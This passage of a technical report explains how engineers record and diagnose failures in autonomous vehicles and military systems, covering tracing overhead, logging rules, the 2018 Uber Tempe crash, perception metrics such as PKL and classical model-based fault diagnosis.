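Raw camera images take up far more space than a list of the objects the software tracks in them, but a neural network's activations can take up even more. An uncompressed image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with three bytes per pixel, is about 6.2 megabytes. At 30 images a second, eight cameras produce about 1.5 gigabytes a second, or 5.4 terabytes an hour. A list of 100 tracked objects, with 100 bytes for each and ten updates a second, takes up 0.36 gigabytes an hour, about 15,000 times less. A network with ten million activations per image, at two bytes each, would produce 600 megabytes a second for each camera, more than three times the camera's output.

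Video compression greatly reduces these figures, but most methods discard detail. Neural networks can be sensitive to that detail, so a replay from compressed video may not reproduce the original decision. Sparrow and colleagues also expected limited space, weight and power in military systems to restrict which recorders testers could install.

Engineers can save storage space by recording only some of a system's updates. Suppose the perception software updates ten times a second and the recorder keeps one update a second. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a plastic bag for three consecutive updates, the recorder has only a 30% chance of catching the error. In the other 70% of cases, the log shows a correctly identified pedestrian, which is worse than a gap because investigators could wrongly rule out the perception software as the cause.

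Recorders that keep only events have a different weakness. A typical design holds the last half-minute of data in memory and saves it after a trigger such as hard braking or a collision. If the software fails to notice a pedestrian and the car narrowly misses her, nothing triggers the recorder and the data are lost. The saved half-minute may also start too late to show the cause of a failure. If a car lost track of its position two minutes before a crash, the recording would show the wrong position but not how the error began.

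### The cost of tracing

A recorder that saves only the messages between components misses what happens inside them, even with unlimited storage. ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is a framework for building robot software from separate programs called nodes, which exchange messages. Its standard recording tool, rosbag, saves those messages. If a planning node publishes only the plan it chose, the recording won't include the scores of the plans it rejected.

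A tracer makes a short, time-stamped entry whenever a program reaches a chosen point, called a tracepoint. Bédard and colleagues placed tracepoints throughout ROS 2 to record when nodes publish and receive messages and when the resulting computations start and finish. To keep the entries small, the tool records fixed details such as a node's name once, at start-up, and later entries refer to them by an identifying number.

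They then measured how much the tracing slowed the system down. One node sent messages to another at rates between 100 and 2,000 a second, with sizes from 1 to 256 kibibytes. Each of the 16 combinations ran for an hour without tracing and an hour with every tracepoint on. Tracing delayed messages by an average of 0.0033 milliseconds. The car in the example would move a twentieth of a millimetre in that time. The figure is plausible because each message passes ten tracepoints, and in earlier work each tracepoint took about 158 nanoseconds, or 0.0016 milliseconds for all ten.

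The test conditions were favourable, with two nodes running almost alone on a desktop computer that had a real-time operating system and its power-saving features off. The delay was greater at low message rates, which the researchers could not explain. They warned that the overhead could add up on a very busy system or a weak processor, and suggested turning on about half the tracepoints or tracing only some nodes. At 158 nanoseconds each, a hundred thousand tracepoints a second would use 1.6% of one processor core.

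Other tools have had higher overhead. Bédard and colleagues list added delays of 1–15% for their own tool and 2–20% for RAPLET, an earlier one. They also list extra processor use of 30–40% for ROS-Llama and 15–515% for ROS-FM, two monitoring tools that also process the data while the robot runs. These figures don't give a strict ranking because delay and processor use are different kinds of overhead.

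The researchers also used tracing to diagnose a delay in a simulated driving system. A node was supposed to run a computation every 100 milliseconds, using the latest message from each of six sources, but one interval lasted 107.8 milliseconds. The ROS 2 trace showed the delay but not the reason. By combining it with a trace of the operating system, they found that the node had waited 9.9 milliseconds for a free processor because other programs were competing for it. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes a later tool that also combines the two kinds of trace and draws a diagram of which computations have to wait for which others.

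Such a trace contains the timing of decisions and little of their content. It would show that the car's planner received an object list late, but not that the list identified the pedestrian as a plastic bag. To diagnose a wrong decision, testers also need the recorded content.

### How a recorder can change the behaviour it records

A recorder uses the same processor, memory and network as the software it observes. If the recorder delays a message slightly, the next computation may start without that message and use an older one. The car then makes its decision from older information, so testers are measuring a system that behaves differently than it would without the recorder.

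The size of the effect depends on the delay. Suppose a planner runs every 100 milliseconds and uses the latest object list, which also arrives every 100 milliseconds but at a random point in the cycle. An extra delay of 0.0033 milliseconds makes the planner miss the new list about once in 30,000 cycles, or once every 50 minutes. A recorder that adds 5 milliseconds makes it miss one list in twenty, or one every two seconds. Most of these misses would be harmless, since the older list is only a tenth of a second out of date, but some faults appear only under particular timing, and the recorder can either cause or hide them.

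Testers can check whether recording changes a system's behaviour by running the same scenarios many times with the recorder on and off. Bédard and colleagues compared message delays, not behaviour, so their result makes such a change unlikely but doesn't rule it out for a particular robot. Engineers can also leave the recorder in place permanently. It still affects the timing, but the system in service is then the same as the one they tested.

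### Built-in recording and the right to use it

Porter and colleagues recommended permanent recording for nearly all military systems that use AI or autonomy, through what they called a built-in infrastructure for recording data, or BIRD. BIRD consists of the instruments inside the decision-making software and everything needed to collect, transmit, store and protect their data. Early in testing, when nobody knows which variables matter, the system may have to record all of them. After it enters service, recording a small core of them may be enough, but engineers should be able to resume recording the others after an accident or an update. The IDA team wanted BIRD in the formal requirements from the start, because software programmes that left data handling until later had ended in chaos.

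A BIRD would also let testers learn from ordinary missions. For example, the military might approve an autonomous aircraft only for reconnaissance. During those flights, the aircraft could record what it would have done if allowed to jam enemy equipment, and evaluators could judge those decisions before approving the riskier task. But because the aircraft never carries out the recorded decisions, nobody learns how the enemy would have responded or what the aircraft would have done next, a limit the IDA team did not discuss when proposing the method.

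The recordings are a security risk. An enemy who could read them might work out how the system makes decisions, and one who could alter them might corrupt its future training or evaluation. Porter and colleagues therefore wanted the data to be secure at every step. They left the demands on test infrastructure to a planned second part of their paper, so they propose a design principle without a costed plan.

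Testers may also be unable to instrument a system for commercial reasons. Porter and colleagues reported that the programmes they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions and, to protect their algorithms, would not let testers instrument the systems. Testers therefore faced a black box even when the developer understood the system well. The paper mentions "several systems" without naming or counting them, so it does not show how often this happens. Porter and colleagues recommended that the Department of Defense obtain rights to the decision software and its data, though they expected developers to resist and noted that the department had lost disputes over such rights before.

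The rules have since moved in that direction. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) makes programme managers responsible for ensuring that testers can get the relevant datasets, the trained models and the associated data rights. Under the manual, test organisations should also help shape contracts so that they get access to a model's architecture and trained parameters. Testers can then recompute a network's activations for any input they have, but to reconstruct the activations from a failed run, they still need the inputs recorded during that run.

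### Inferring internal states from outside

Testers without access to a system's internal state can try to infer it from what they can observe. *A Software Tool for Evaluating Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Homaifar and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that does this for drones. It compares the flight data that drones transmit with the simulator's record of where everything really is, then infers which state a drone is in and what it has perceived. For instance, if a drone stops searching and starts circling a target, it has probably detected the target.

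The inference depends on the researchers' assumptions about the drone's internal states and the conditions for moving between them, and a tool of this kind can't recognise a state that is missing from its list. The same behaviour may also have several causes. For example, waiting for instructions is only one reason a drone might circle. The researchers needed access to the drone's real internal logic to validate the inferences, but an outside tester lacks that access. They also gave no figure for accuracy. *Automatic Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) extended the work to run large batches of scenarios and report likely root causes, using a form of logic that allows for uncertain data. It used the same drone demonstrator, so neither paper shows how well the approach transfers to another system.

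Some questions about an autonomous system can't be answered by observing it from outside. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) turns British driving rules into checks that a computer can run on a vehicle's behaviour. One rule tells drivers to check their blind spot before changing lane. A car that changes lane safely may have checked or may have been lucky, and its position and speed are the same in both cases. The paper concludes that, to check this rule, the car's control software would have to report what it had perceived.

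### What current rules require

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, in effect since 9 December 2024, comes closest to requiring internal records. During operational tests of military systems, test organisations must collect data to determine whether a system can "perceive its environment, process associated logic, and engage in mission-relevant tasks." These abilities correspond roughly to perception, reasoning and selection. But the manual does not require the data to come from inside the software, so testers could try to meet the requirement by observing behaviour. It also excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends internal logs but, in its own words, "is not a directive".

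United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's continuous attention. It requires a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving. The recorder logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use.

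These recorded events help to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but they include no detected objects, predictions or rejected plans. The car in the example would probably leave no entry, because the regulation treats a collision risk as imminent only if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid the collision, and this car braked at 3 m/s².

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) also requires that high-risk systems technically allow for the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system." The events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after it goes on sale or monitoring its operation. Providers could choose to log an internal state, such as a low confidence score, but the article doesn't require any particular one. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database,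 the log must include the input that led to a match.

Article 12 covers software for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, including language-model agents that do this work. It does not apply to purely military systems, or directly to cars, which have their own approval laws. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

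## How do the records show which stage of a decision failed?

Investigators follow the records in the order in which the machine made its decision, and look for the earliest mistake that affected the outcome. Suppose the car in the previous section had not braked for the pedestrian at the roadside. They would check the three stages in turn:

1. Perception failed if the car's list of objects didn't match ground truth when the planner used it. The list might show a plastic bag, put the pedestrian two metres too far from the lane, or include the correct entry only after the planner had chosen.
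2. Reasoning failed if the list was right but the software predicted that a pedestrian walking steadily towards the lane would stand still.
3. Selection failed if the software correctly expected a collision but gave braking a higher cost than keeping its speed.

Reasoning and selection are harder to check than perception because a sensible prediction can be wrong and a sensible choice can end badly, as may happen when a pedestrian turns round without warning. Investigators have to judge both stages by the information the software had at the time.

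The earliest mistake may also be harmless. If the car labels the pedestrian as a cyclist but brakes the same way for both, the wrong label doesn't affect how it brakes. Investigators can find out whether an error mattered by correcting it and rerunning the decision.

### Replaying a run with correct information

In a substitution test, investigators replay the run but give the planner the true objects instead of the detected ones. If the car now brakes, the failure depended on the perception errors. If it still doesn't brake, they can also replace the predicted paths with correct ones. If the car fails again, it has a fault in selection or lacks information that its world model was not designed to hold.

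*A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) gives examples from a simulated car with a lidar-based object detector. In some runs, the detector's errors led to collisions that would not have happened if the car had used ground-truth values instead. In another run, the car stopped because the detector reported a nonexistent object with one corner in the car's lane.

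A substitution test can mislead when there are two faults. Suppose the car mislabels a pedestrian, but even with the correct label it would have wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would stay on the pavement. Correcting the label alone doesn't prevent the collision, so perception seems not to be at fault. Investigators therefore have to correct the stages in combination as well as one at a time. Even then, some faults can't be told apart, as the next section explains.

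The planner may need repair even if the failure disappears when it is given perfect perception. No detector is perfect, so a planner that hits someone because their detected position was off by 20 centimetres should leave more room. If the corrected input makes the car brake, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and investigators need a simulator to find out what would have happened next.

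### Telling one kind of fault from another

Investigators can use the same method to tell an incorrect world model from an incomplete one. In the IDA example of a car that brakes badly on ice, the car would still brake badly even if investigators corrected every entry in the world model. If its braking improves when they add the temperature, the model was incomplete. A model can also hold the right kind of information in too little detail. Sparrow and colleagues point out that knowing it has rained in the past week is less useful than knowing it has been raining for half an hour. They recommend looking for such gaps early in development.

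If a trained network caused the failure, developers need to know whether the problem lies in the algorithm or the training data. They can retrain the same algorithm on better data, then train a different algorithm on the original data, and see which change helps. For example, a network that learned about cats only from house cats and tigers should do better on cougars after cougars are added to its training data.

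Rare events make this comparison unreliable. Developers with only 20 pictures of an event may copy each one 50 times so that the network doesn't ignore it. If they then set aside a random tenth of the 1,000 copies for testing, every test picture will also be in the training set, and any algorithm that memorises pictures will score well. If they instead set aside a tenth of the originals before copying, they will have only two test pictures. Either way, they learn little from the test about how the network will handle a new example.

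### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 metres a second), with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

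The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for that label. For example, it expected a vehicle to keep moving along its lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and started again. The records show what this did to its predictions:

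| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between left lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
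| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

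The software was designed to hold back braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the collision was still unavoidable within those limits, the software did not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres.

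### Which explanations survived

In June 2018, seventeen months before the NTSB adopted its report, Sparrow and colleagues listed four possible explanations for the crash. They called these explanations speculative and wrote that investigators would need the car's world model to choose among them.

The records show that the software never identified the woman as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or "other" instead. None of these labels meant a harmless object, such as a plastic bag, but "other" came closest, because the software ignored objects with that label unless they were directly in the car's path.

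The car may have misjudged where she was in relation to the road, though nothing in the records suggests a large error. However, the NTSB worked out her path largely from the car's own sensor data, so it had no fully independent ground truth. She is visible in the video recordings for only about the last two seconds.

The recorded predictions rule out the IDA team's third suggestion, that the software had expected her to be out of the way in time. The software never predicted that she would cross the road at all. The reasoning stage did fail, but in a way the IDA team had not listed.

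The last suggested explanation was that the software had recognised the hazard but left the response to the operator to avoid reacting to false alarms. This is largely what happened in the final 1.2 seconds, but it doesn't explain the preceding 4.4 seconds, when the software was tracking an object and had identified no danger.

The IDA team also asked whether hardware might have failed. The software reported no sensor or system faults during the trip, and Uber had calibrated the sensors five days earlier. This makes a broken sensor unlikely, although the software wouldn't have reported a fault it couldn't detect.

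### Prediction or braking?

The recorded speeds allow a rough check of which failure mattered more. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was moving at 19.3 metres a second with about 22 metres left. The deceleration needed to stop in that distance is

*v*² / 2*d* = 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s²

This was more than the software's braking limit of 7 m/s², but less than the 9 m/s² that police measured for the car on that road. The software could also increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. If only the one-second wait had been removed, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

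At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car had about 46 metres left and could have stopped in about 42 without exceeding either of its braking limits. It would have just stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly by then and braked at once, so the path prediction looks like the decisive failure.

The predictions failed partly because the labels kept changing. Each change made the software discard its data on the pedestrian's earlier movement, leaving its world model incomplete as well as incorrect. A steady but wrong label would probably not have helped, because the software predicted travel along the left lane whenever "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough. A steady "pedestrian" label might have helped, because the software could then have used her observed speed and direction, but it was not programmed to assume that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.

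The timeline also doesn't show whether the software mislabelled her because of the algorithm, the training data, the way it combined its sensors' readings, or some mixture of these. To find out, investigators would have had to retrain or alter the software and run it on the same sensor data.

Uber later ran its September 2018 software on data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that this version identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Among other changes, the new version kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks and no longer held back braking. The result suggests that the changes together would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which of them were necessary.

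Volvo simulated how its standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have responded. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, it resembles a substitution test, but it also replaced Uber's planner with Volvo's braking system. Neither simulation ran the original Uber software with the correct label and everything else unchanged, which would have been the most direct test of the perception failure.

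Investigators also depended on Uber for the records. They confirmed the car's speed and movement with data from separate Volvo modules, but the labels and predicted paths came only from Uber's system.

### Evidence from outside the software

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch both the road and the automated system as the probable cause, rather than any of these software failures. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Those findings came mostly from other evidence.

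A camera facing the operator showed that she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. Phone records showed that she had been streaming a video throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log recorded no such activity. The NTSB estimated from the road layout and lighting that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin responding in time.

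Interviews and company records revealed problems that no log of the car's decisions could contain. Uber had no corporate safety plan, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators said they occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The company trained its operators for this hazard but had not designed the software to account for it.

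### When a person and a machine fail together

Uber's design relied on the operator in an emergency but did not alert her when the one-second wait began. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. She was watching a video, but the design also left very little time to react for an operator who was counting on an earlier warning.

The radar operator from the first section, who keeps missing a threat, could be in a similar position even if nobody is careless. Suppose each alert stays on the screen for three seconds and the operator is required to check the screen every five. If alerts appear at random moments, two in five will vanish before the next check. The software displays every alert correctly and the operator follows the procedure, so the fault is the mismatch between how long alerts last and how often the operator checks. Testers would find it by comparing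 the alert log with a record of where the operator was looking. If other trained operators missed the same share of alerts, replacing the operator would not help.

Two teammates can also fail because each follows a plan that would have worked if the other had shared it. A drone might search the north of an area, assuming its human partner is covering the south, while the partner also searches the north, assuming the drone is covering the south. Sparrow and colleagues warn that such a failure may be impossible to assign to either one. Tate and Sparrow (2018) recall in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that engineers found it fairly easy to make an early autopilot hold an aircraft's heading and altitude, but much harder to design a way for pilots and autopilots to work together without occasionally crashing.

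On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB's preliminary findings include a message that the car's software sent to a remote assistant after the car stopped: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on.

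The message indicates that the software had detected a possible school bus but needed help determining whether its signals were active. Driving on was consistent with the agent's answer, so the agent made the immediate error. The design may also have been at fault, depending on the software's confidence that the stop arms were out, what the agent could see, and whether the software should have rejected an answer that contradicted its sensors.

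Only an internal record could have revealed this exchange. To a bystander, the January incident would have looked like the fault Waymo had tried to fix a month earlier. Waymo had then announced a recall over a software issue that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then continuing, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said it believed recent fixes were sufficient. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page still listed the case as ongoing in June 2026, so the account may change.

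### Perception errors that never change the plan

The mislabelling in Tempe mattered because it changed the predicted path. Many perception errors have no such effect, and standard accuracy scores don't distinguish these from dangerous errors. Researchers commonly rank object detectors by mean average precision, which combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector finds. Missing a parked car far away can lower this score as much as missing a car that is braking just ahead.

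Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed measuring how much the errors change the driving plan. They trained a neural network to act as a planner. Given a map and the objects detected over the past two seconds, it assigns a probability to each place the car might be during the next four seconds. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then compare the two sets of probabilities. Their measure, Planning KL-divergence or PKL, adds up the differences over the future moments:

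PKL = Σ over moments of *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*), where *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ over places of *P*(*x*) ln[*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

*P*(*x*) is the probability of place *x* given the true objects, and *Q*(*x*) is its probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores zero.

In a simplified example, a planner assigns probabilities to only two possible places at a single moment, "stopped" and "moving on". Given the true objects, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector misses a pedestrian ahead and they become 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. If it misses a parked car instead and they become 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is about 0.002. Each case would count as one missed object in an accuracy score.

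The researchers tested the measure, PKL, on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They removed five vehicles at a time from each scene's list of objects. PKL grew worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while the usual nuScenes score, which includes mean average precision, stayed about the same. A leading detector's worst result by PKL was a false object just in front of the car, which made the planner predict a stop. One of its best results included several pedestrians who weren't there, but they did not affect the car's plan because it was waiting at a traffic light.

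The researchers also asked online workers to compare two sets of detection errors in the same scene and choose the more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers' choices matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time. The researchers had picked scenes where PKL and the usual score ranked the errors differently, so the 79% applies only to scenes of that kind. Some workers' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task, and nobody checked the answers against actual collisions.

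Guo, Caesar and colleagues (*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, 2020) then applied PKL to every detector submitted to the nuScenes challenge. PKL scores correlated somewhat with mean average precision, but the two metrics responded differently to heavy traffic, higher speed, curved roads and intersections. The results show that PKL measures something different, but they do not show that it predicts crashes better. Two of the researchers had helped invent PKL.

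PKL scores an error as worse the more it changes the plan, which *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) identifies as a weakness. For example, stopping gently for a falsely detected obstacle on an empty road could change the plan a lot without harming anyone, while an error that moves the car half a metre sideways could change the plan less but cause the car to hit a cyclist.

The PKL score also depends on the planner. Philion and colleagues' network receives the outlines of detected objects but not their labels, so PKL would have been zero if a detector had given the Tempe pedestrian the right position and outline but labeled her a vehicle. But in Uber's planner, the label affected the prediction. PKL can help developers compare detectors, but to diagnose a particular failure, investigators need to substitute the correct objects into the planner that was running at the time.

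### Faults to fix, trade off or endure

Once developers know which stage failed, they still need to find out whether they can repair it. IDA's radar could be repaired if it missed fast vehicles, but not necessarily if it missed slow or stationary ones. Testers can investigate this by replaying recorded echoes with different detection thresholds. If one threshold gives enough detections and few enough false alarms, developers can use it. If every gain in detections brings more false alarms, someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept. If the echoes from the target and the background are identical, no threshold will separate them, and the operators must either add another sensor or accept that the radar will miss those targets.

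For many autonomous systems it is hard to know which of these applies. Radar engineers have a theory that explains why fast targets are easy to detect and stationary ones hard. Sparrow and colleagues point out that developers often have no comparable theory for machine decisions, so when they fail to find a repair, they can't tell whether one exists.

The Tempe software discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber fixed this by keeping the positions, which has no obvious drawback. Uber also removed the one-second wait, but that involved a trade-off because it might have caused more false emergency stops. Uber reported no increase, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show what would happen at the 44 mph of the crash.

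On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child had minor injuries. According to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*, Waymo said its software detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If so, the collision looks unavoidable at first, because the child had been hidden and better perception could hardly have helped.

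The car's speed was still a choice. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it from about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²)). If Waymo's approximate figures are right, driving slightly slower past the school might have prevented the collision, though the journey would have taken longer.

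## When do the measurements single out one cause?

Measurements single out one cause when every other possible cause would have produced at least one different reading. Whether they can do so depends on how the system's parts connect and where testers can take readings, so engineers can often check this before anything fails. The theory comes from two 1987 papers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

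Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, starts from a description of how each part behaves when it works and how the parts connect. If the observations contradict the assumption that every part works, at least one part is faulty. Write SD for the system description and OBS for the observations. A set of parts Δ is a diagnosis if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {*c* works normally, for every part *c* outside Δ}

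is consistent, and if removing any part from Δ would bring the contradiction back. A diagnosis is therefore minimal, but it need not have the fewest parts. A two-part diagnosis can stand beside a one-part diagnosis as long as neither of its two parts would explain the observations alone.

De Kleer and Williams (1987) independently arrived at an equivalent definition in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* and added a method for choosing the next measurement. Both papers use the same small circuit as an example.

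### Three multipliers and two adders

The circuit has five inputs, with values 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Three multipliers (M1 to M3) each multiply two of them, and two adders (A1 and A2) add up the products.

| Part | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = 3 × 2 | 6 |
| M2 | Y = 2 × 3 | 6 |
| M3 | Z = 2 × 3 | 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

Testers measure the two outputs and find that F is 10 and G is 12. Since each of the five parts may be working or faulty, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of faulty parts, including the empty set.

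To narrow these down, testers look for conflicts, which are sets of parts that can't all be working. The wrong output gives the first conflict. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, F would be 12, so at least one of them is faulty.

The correct output, G = 12, gives a second conflict. If M3 and A2 work, Z is 6, so Y must be 6. If M1 and A1 also work, X is 6 and F should be 12. But F is 10, so at least one of M1, M3, A1 and A2 is faulty.

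A diagnosis has to include at least one part from each conflict. A1 and M1 appear in both, so either could be the only faulty part. M2 appears only in the first, so it needs a partner from the second, either A2 or M3. That gives four minimal diagnoses:

- A1 alone
- M1 alone
- M2 and A2
- M2 and M3

A fault in M2 can explain the measurements only if M3 or A2 is also faulty. If M2 outputs 4, F is 10, but G would also be 10 unless M3 outputs 8 or A2 adds 2 too many.

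The two measurements have ruled out only five of the 32 sets: no fault, M2 alone, M3 alone, A2 alone, and M3 with A2. The other 27 are the four diagnoses and the larger sets that contain at least one of them. In bigger systems the list can become unmanageable because the number of diagnoses can grow exponentially with the number of parts, as Siddiqi and Huang point out. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that Reiter's published procedure for finding all the diagnoses could miss some, and they gave a corrected version.

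### Choosing the next measurement

Measuring X, between M1 and A1, would distinguish the two single-fault diagnoses. If only M1 is faulty, X must be 4, since A1 correctly added it to 6 and got 10. If only A1 is faulty, X must be 6. A reading of 4 would therefore leave M1 as the only minimal diagnosis, while a reading of 6 would rule out the diagnosis that only M1 is faulty and leave the other three.

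Y would be a poor choice for this purpose because it would be 6 under either single fault. A reading can also contradict every diagnosis on the list. In one of Reiter's examples, Y is 5, but the single faults predict 6 and the pairs predict 4. M2 must then be faulty, but its error is too small to explain F, so M1 or A1 must be faulty too. For G to be 12, M3 or A2 must also be faulty. The reading replaces four diagnoses of one or two faulty parts with four diagnoses of three faulty parts each.

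To choose between possible measurements, de Kleer and Williams used entropy, which measures how much uncertainty remains. If the diagnoses have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

It is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each possible measurement, testers work out the entropy that each result would leave, weight it by the probability of that result, and add up:

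expected *H* after measuring *x* = Σ over values *v* of *P*(*x* = *v*) × *H*(after *x* = *v*)

The best measurement is the one expected to leave the lowest entropy. If only the two single faults are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. Measuring X would reduce it to zero, and measuring Y wouldn't change it. When de Kleer and Williams included the multiple faults and gave each part an independent 1% chance of failing, the expected reductions were 0.72 for X, 0.06 for Y and 0.03 for Z. They chose each measurement by its immediate effect on entropy, because comparing sequences of measurements would take too much computation.

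The same method shows where to measure in a chain of components. De Kleer and Williams connected four inverters in a chain, each of which turns a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. An input of 1 should come out as 1, but it comes out as 0. The best place to measure is the middle of the chain. If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as the others, measuring right after it is slightly better.

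A driverless car is roughly such a chain if it passes results from detection to tracking, then to prediction, then to planning. Its recorder may already have saved every result, but comparing each one with ground truth takes work. An investigator could start by checking the tracks, or the detections if the detector is known to be the weakest stage.

### A probable diagnosis that was wrong

De Kleer and Williams also ran their program on the five-part circuit after planting two faults. M2's output was 2 too low and A2's was 2 too high, so the errors cancelled at G. The table shows the program's leading diagnoses after each reading.

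| Reading | Leading diagnoses | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | No fault | 0.951 |
| F = 10 | A1, M1 or M2 alone | 0.323 each |
| G = 12 | A1 or M1 alone | 0.478 each |
| X = 6 | A1 alone | 0.942 |
| Y = 4 | M2 and A2, or M2 and M3 | just under 0.5 each |
| Z = 6 | M2 and A2 | 0.970 |

After the third reading, the program calculated a 94% probability of a fault in A1, although A1 was working. De Kleer and Williams suggested that testers could stop once the probability of a diagnosis approached a threshold such as 90%, or a higher one if a mistake would be serious. A tester who stopped at 90% here would have replaced the wrong part.

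The program's probabilities were reasonable given the assumption that parts fail independently and rarely. That assumption made double faults look very unlikely, but this was a double fault. Even after the last reading, A1, M1 and M3 each had a 1% chance of being faulty, because a broken part can still give the right answer for some inputs. Only tests with different inputs could show whether those parts were working.

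The method also assumes that measuring the circuit doesn't disturb it and that a faulty part behaves the same way each time. The second assumption would exclude a robot whose fault comes and goes with the timing of its messages. *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults* (Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu) extended the theory to intermittent faults in machines that process a stream of objects, such as printers.

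### Faults that a log can never reveal

Testers can choose another point to measure in the circuit, but an investigator with only an event log has to use whatever the designers decided to record. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues defined diagnosability for this situation. A fault is diagnosable if, within some limited number of events after it occurs, an investigator can always be certain from the log that it happened. It isn't diagnosable if a faulty run and a fault-free run can produce the same record indefinitely.

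Suppose a car's detector freezes, and another program keeps resending its last list of objects ten times a second. If the log records only that a list was sent, a healthy car produces the same entries, so the log can't reveal the fault, however long the car drives. Recording whether the list has changed would help in traffic, but not on an empty road, where a healthy detector also keeps sending the same empty list. If each entry includes the time of the image used to make the list, the first entry after the freeze is enough to diagnose the fault, because it repeats an old time, which a healthy detector never does.

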